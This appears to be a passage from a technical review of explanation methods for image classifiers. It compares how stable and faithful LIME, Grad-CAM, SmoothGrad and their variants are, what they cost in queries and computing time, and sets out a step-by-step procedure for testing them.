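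### Do equally accurate models have similar explanations?

Replacing the classifier can also change an explanation. Lin and colleagues show that if two models' outputs differ by at most δ on every input, their occlusion or Shapley explanations of the same image differ by at most 2√d · δ. For d = 60 superpixels and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.15. Two models with similar accuracy don't necessarily meet this condition.

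In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared models that predict how authentic people think an AI-generated image looks. These models predict a rating rather than a class, but the explanation methods work the same way. The researchers took six pretrained networks, left their weights unchanged and trained small prediction modules on top. They trained ten modules per network, each with different random starting weights and training images, using a collection of 1,367 images.

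The table's first two numeric columns show correlations between predicted and human ratings, before and after removing the effect of image quality. The last two show average correlations between the explanations from the ten versions of each model.

| Network | Human ratings | Quality removed | Grad-CAM agreement | LIME agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
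| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Ten versions of the same network produced similar explanations, but this was a fairly easy test because the versions shared all their pretrained weights. Retraining whole networks could produce much larger differences. Even in this test, the top 5% of pixels in DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps had an average IoU of only 0.41, although the versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.90.

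Explanations from different networks agreed much less. The correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and generally low for LIME. For a third method, which covers small squares of the image at several sizes, the correlations were close to zero except between the two VGG networks, where the correlation was 0.35. For Grad-CAM and LIME, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each network before comparing networks, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the disagreement. LIME's maps deserve less weight because its surrogates fitted the models only moderately well, with an average R² of about 0.44 to 0.60.

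The models were less alike than their scores suggest. If two sets of predictions correlate with the same human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.22. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, which suggests the models made partly different errors.

Some of the explanations probably should differ. The VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the other four also picked up something specific to authenticity. A correct explanation of a VGG model would show what it uses to judge quality, even if another model with a similar score relies on different parts of the image. The disagreement is a serious problem for a psychologist who wants to know what people look at, because the scores don't indicate which model's explanation to rely on. Someone debugging a single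 model only needs that model's explanation to be correct.

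## What does stability cost in fidelity and computing time?

Averaging an explanation with something that changes less, such as a prior or the explanations of nearby images, nearly always makes it more stable, but the average describes the classifier's behaviour at that image less accurately. Suppose a small change to an image lowers the correct attribution of a region from 0.30 to 0.10. If BayLIME gave half the weight to a fixed prior of 0.30, its attribution would be 0.30 before the change and 0.20 after it. The attribution changes by only half as much as it should, which improves the stability score, but the second value is twice the correct one.

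### How smoothing can hide the classifier's behaviour

Tan and Tian (2023), two of the three developers of GLIME, prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust classifier has robust explanations "for free". For other classifiers, they propose smoothing, which replaces the output at each image with a weighted average of the outputs at nearby images. They prove that smoothing makes explanations strictly more robust, but argue that it can also make them less faithful, whatever the model. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report that tests on six explanation methods and four networks agreed with the theory.

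SmoothGrad shows where the loss comes from. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the same result as averaging the outputs first and then taking the gradient:

E[∇f(x + z)] = ∇E[f(x + z)], with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

SmoothGrad's map is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier, which usually differs from the classifier in use. In the previous section's example, the probability of "lion" was 0.9 − |x − 0.5|, where x was the brightness of a region. At x = 0.3 the slope is 1. SmoothGrad gives 0.95 with σ = 0.1 but only 0.38 with σ = 0.4, assuming the formula also holds outside the usual brightness range. With σ = 0.4, many of the noisy copies have x above 0.5, where the slope is −1, so the average hides most of the effect of brightening the region.

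Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe the same trade-off for a different kind of stability. They ask how much a gradient map changes when someone retrains the network on slightly different data. Their limit on this change shrinks as σ grows, in proportion to

(1/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where β measures how quickly the gradient of the training loss can change and c sets the size of the training steps. Their limit on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps grows in proportion to σ. If βc = 1, doubling the noise lowers the first limit by 29% and doubles the second. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the real errors change at these rates, but Ye and Farnia say that their experiments on standard image data sets confirmed the trade-off.

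### Why smoothing sometimes improves fidelity

Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing improved stability and fidelity together. The table shows their results before and after applying SmoothGrad to two gradient methods. Lower is better for both max-sensitivity and infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the output. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows, the attributions are also multiplied by the difference between the image and a baseline.

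| Data set | Method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Plain gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

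Smoothing improved fidelity by a large amount only on MNIST. On ImageNet, it roughly halved sensitivity and left infidelity almost unchanged.

Yeh and colleagues also prove that the infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed explanations nearby. C₁ is small when the classifier responds to large changes in much the same way at all the nearby images, while the explanations' predictions of those responses are far off. C₂ is small when the nearby explanations err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels their errors. With C₁ = 0.04 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.83 and smoothing must help. With C₁ = 0.16 and the same C₂, it is 2.5 and the theorem promises nothing. The theorem's stated condition allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but the formula makes sense only below 1/4, where the denominator is positive.

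The disagreement with Tan and Tian comes largely from different definitions of fidelity. Ye and Farnia define it as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so smoothing can only lower it. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in one common setting, Tan and Tian's measure also amounts to closeness to the gradient. The plain gradient is perfect by that standard, so smoothing cannot improve on it. Yeh and colleagues instead test how well an explanation predicts the effect of substantial changes to the image, such as removing a square patch.

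A function with a small ripple shows how both results can be right. Let x be the change in a region's brightness, and suppose the class score changes by x + 0.1 sin(20x). At x = 0 the slope is 3, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives an average slope of 1.27.

| Change in brightness | Actual change in score | Predicted by plain gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
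| 0.50 | 0.446 | 1.500 | 0.635 |

The plain gradient accurately predicts the effect of a tiny change but is off by a factor of three for a large one. SmoothGrad is much better for the large change because it averages out the ripple. Too much noise would also average out the larger features of the function, as it did with the peak. When Yeh and colleagues widened the smoothing range, infidelity first fell and then rose.

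*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly worsened the scores of RISE and ScoreCAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, on the usual fidelity tests, insertion and deletion. A score combining the two tests stayed about the same, and fidelity scores rose on the paper's own "robust" versions of the measures. Those versions reward both stability and fidelity, so they can't show whether improving one worsened the other.

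### When stability costs no fidelity

If the classifier is linear around the image, the gradient is the same everywhere nearby and smoothing has nothing to hide. Tadesse and colleagues make the trade-off explicit by choosing explanations that minimise a weighted sum of unfaithfulness and instability. For two similar inputs with gradients g₁ and g₂, a simple version of their sum is

(e₁ − g₁)² + (e₂ − g₂)² + ρ(e₁ − e₂)²

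where e₁ and e₂ are the explanations and ρ is the importance of robustness. On the two sides of the peak, the gradients are 1 and −1, and the best explanations are 1/(1 + 2ρ) and −1/(1 + 2ρ). With ρ = 0 they equal the gradients. With ρ = 0.5 they are 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap between them has halved and each is wrong by 0.5. If the two gradients are equal, the sum is zero at e₁ = e₂ = g₁ for any ρ, and robustness is free.

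This method lets the user directly set the balance between fidelity and robustness. Tadesse and colleagues report that adjusting SmoothGrad's noise level doesn't do this reliably, because both can change unexpectedly.

Removing instability caused by random masks also doesn't reduce fidelity. More samples bring LIME closer to the explanation it would converge to anyway, so the only drawback is the extra computing time.

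Tan and Tian's claim about robust classifiers holds for gradient methods only if "robust" also means that the gradient changes slowly. In the "lion" example, the probability never changes faster than the brightness, but the gradient still flips at the peak. Subhash and colleagues likewise note that an explanation can change faster than the function it describes.

Training a classifier to be robust may make it less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 results from the previous section, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. Yeh and colleagues found that it made gradient explanations both less sensitive and more faithful, but they point out that it requires permission to change the model. If a classifier is already in use, retraining it produces a different classifier, and explanations of the new one may not apply to the original. The same objection applies to smoothing the classifier,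 unless its owner also uses the smoothed version to make predictions.

How much fidelity to give up depends on the task. Ye and Farnia recommend high fidelity for debugging a misclassification and high stability for scientific discovery, such as finding which part of the retina reveals anaemia. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when working out what the model would do in other cases. Deciding whether to trust one prediction is closer to auditing, so it also favours fidelity.

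### How long does an explanation take?

LIME spends nearly all its time running the classifier, and making the attributions ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many queries.

Zhao and colleagues found that, with the network InceptionV3, an application that needed an answer within 20 seconds had time for only about 100 samples, or 0.2 seconds per sample. In 2026, Lindl and colleagues timed LIME on the same network with an Nvidia L40, a data-centre graphics processor, and an explanation took 4.4 seconds on average. With LIME's default of 1,000 samples, that is 4.4 milliseconds per sample, about 45 times as fast as Zhao and colleagues found.

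At the newer speed, 20 seconds would allow about 4,500 samples. In the earlier example of run-to-run noise, this would cut the standard deviation of an attribution from 0.040 to 0.006. Anyone with a good graphics processor and a network of this size can therefore avoid much of LIME's inconsistency at 100 samples. The inconsistency remains a problem for much larger networks and for classifiers behind a web interface that limits or charges for queries.

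More realistic fills take longer. With masks widened by five pixels, LIME-G averaged 9.0 seconds and LILI 12.4. In 12.4 seconds, ordinary LIME could take about 2,800 samples and reduce its noise by 40%. However, extra samples can't correct an error that comes from the fill colour, which is the problem more realistic fills address.

### How much does a stability test cost?

Testing an explanation's stability takes far more computation than producing the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 40 LIME evaluations when searching for the worst change to an image. At 1,000 queries per explanation, that is 40,000 queries for one image. Averaging ten runs at each step, to avoid mistaking random noise for input instability, raises the total to 400,000. The table converts these totals into time at the two speeds above.

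| Task | Queries | At 4.4 ms each | At 0.2 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation | 1,000 | 4.4 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 40 search steps | 40,000 | 3 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 40 steps, ten runs each | 400,000 | 30 minutes | 22 hours |
| The same for 100 images | 40 million | 49 hours | 93 days |

Fixing the random seed is a cheaper way to remove most of the noise when the superpixels stay the same. Both images then get the same masks, and the difference between their explanations is

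β̂(x′) − β̂(x) = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀW(y′ − y)

where y and y′ are the outputs for the two images. The noise then depends on how badly a linear formula fits the change in the outputs, which is usually much smaller than the outputs themselves.

Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 0.2 for the outputs but only 0.02 for their change. With 1,000 samples and an average weight of 0.5, the difference between two attributions has a standard deviation of 0.018 if each uses new masks and 0.0013 if both use the same masks. Reaching 0.0013 by averaging over new masks would take 200 times as many queries.

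### Seven remedies compared

The next table compares the main ways to make an explanation more stable. "No evidence" means that none of the studies discussed so far measured this on images.

| Method | Robustness it improves | What it assumes | Cost in queries | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with more samples | Run-to-run | Many more samples than superpixels | Four times as many to halve the noise | Removes random error but not errors from the fill, kernel or superpixels |
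| DLIME | Run-to-run, completely | Similar examples in the training data | No evidence | No evidence; probably poor for photographs |
| S-LIME | Run-to-run, for the ranking | Measurable gaps between features | Varies; rises steeply for close ranks | No evidence |
| GLIME-Binomial | Run-to-run, mainly with narrow kernels | A width at which some regions are hidden | About the same per run as LIME | Same limit as LIME with Euclidean distance and a matching penalty |
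| BayLIME | Run-to-run and kernel width | A good prior with a suitable weight | Same as LIME, plus the cost of the prior | Mixed results; repeats the prior's errors |
| BayesLIME with focused sampling | Run-to-run; the gain in input stability may be reduced noise | A linear surrogate with equal error variance for equal weights | Fewer than LIME, but the size of the saving is uncertain | Can shift the limit by changing the mix of masks |
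| SmoothGrad | Input stability | Access to gradients and a suitable noise level | One gradient calculation per noisy copy | Can help with modest noise; hides local changes with too much |

LIME with more samples seems the best default for users who can run several thousand queries. It is the easiest remedy to interpret because it doesn't change which explanation LIME converges to. BayesLIME's credible intervals are worth adding even without focused sampling, since they need no further queries. BayLIME suits users who can run fewer queries, as long as they also check the result without the prior.

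If LIME queries the model 1,000 times per image, smoothing its explanation over 50 noisy copies would take 50,000 queries. Smoothing a plain gradient over the same number of copies takes 50 forward and backward passes, so smoothing is practical for gradient methods but rarely for LIME.

None of the seven reliably reduces the dependence on fill colour or superpixels, so users have to test these settings directly.

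### A test procedure for 100,000 queries

The following procedure tests LIME's explanation of one image with 60 superpixels, using 1,000 queries per run. Later steps reuse masks and noise estimates from earlier ones. The noise figures assume the same surrogate error as the examples above.

1. Fix the random seeds and the superpixels, then run LIME twice with the same seed. The attributions should match almost exactly. If they don't, the classifier itself may be random, for example because someone left on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. This step takes 2,000 queries.

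2. Measure the re-run noise with 20 new seeds, which takes 20,000 queries. Calculate each attribution's standard deviation and the average overlap between the top-five lists. With 20 runs, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 16%. In the example it would be about 0.013 for a single run and 0.003 for the average of all 20, which serves as the reference explanation.

3. Vary the settings. Testing other kernel widths or ridge penalties takes no new queries, because they affect only the regression. One can refit the surrogate to the stored masks and outputs, though a very narrow kernel would leave too few effective samples. Other fills and superpixels do need new queries. Two more fills and one more segmentation, with five runs each, take 15,000. Compare each five-run average with the reference. For a new fill, the difference in one attribution has a standard deviation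 of about 0.006 from noise alone, so a change above 0.013 probably reflects the fill. With 60 superpixels, about three would still exceed that limit by chance.

4. Vary the image. Make 30 slightly altered copies and explain each with the same superpixels and masks as the original. Then recompute the superpixels for ten more copies and compare those maps pixel by pixel. Record the class probabilities too. Finally, repeat the worst of the 30 copies with five of the seeds from step 2. This takes about 45,000 queries. If none of the 30 copies fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence, and a deliberate search could still find a much worse change.

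5. Check fidelity. First use the surrogate from one run in step 2 to predict the outputs from another, which gives R² on fresh masks without new queries. Then compute deletion and insertion curves. Hiding or restoring one superpixel at a time gives 61 outputs per curve, so each ranking needs 122 queries. Testing the 20 rankings from step 2, the ten from the other fills and 20 random orders takes 6,100 queries. Use one fill for all the curves. If LIME's rankings do no better than the random ones, stability is no reason to trust them.

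6. Report the cost, including queries, running time, hardware, samples per run and the number of seeds. A result of "stable with 10,000 samples" doesn't apply to a user who can afford only 500.

The steps use about 88,000 of the 100,000 queries. The remaining 12,000 are enough for 12 more runs on the original image if step 2 left the order of the top superpixels unclear. All 100,000 queries would take about seven minutes at Lindl and colleagues' speed, or five and a half hours at 0.2 seconds per query.

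This procedure uses all the queries on one image, which suits a single important prediction. To judge LIME on a whole classifier, it would be better to divide the queries among ten images, because stability varies from image to image. Each image would get 10,000 queries, enough for four runs with different seeds, one run with another fill, four altered copies, and deletion and insertion curves for four LIME rankings and four random ones. The estimates for each image would be rough, but they would show whether LIME is stable on most images or only on some.
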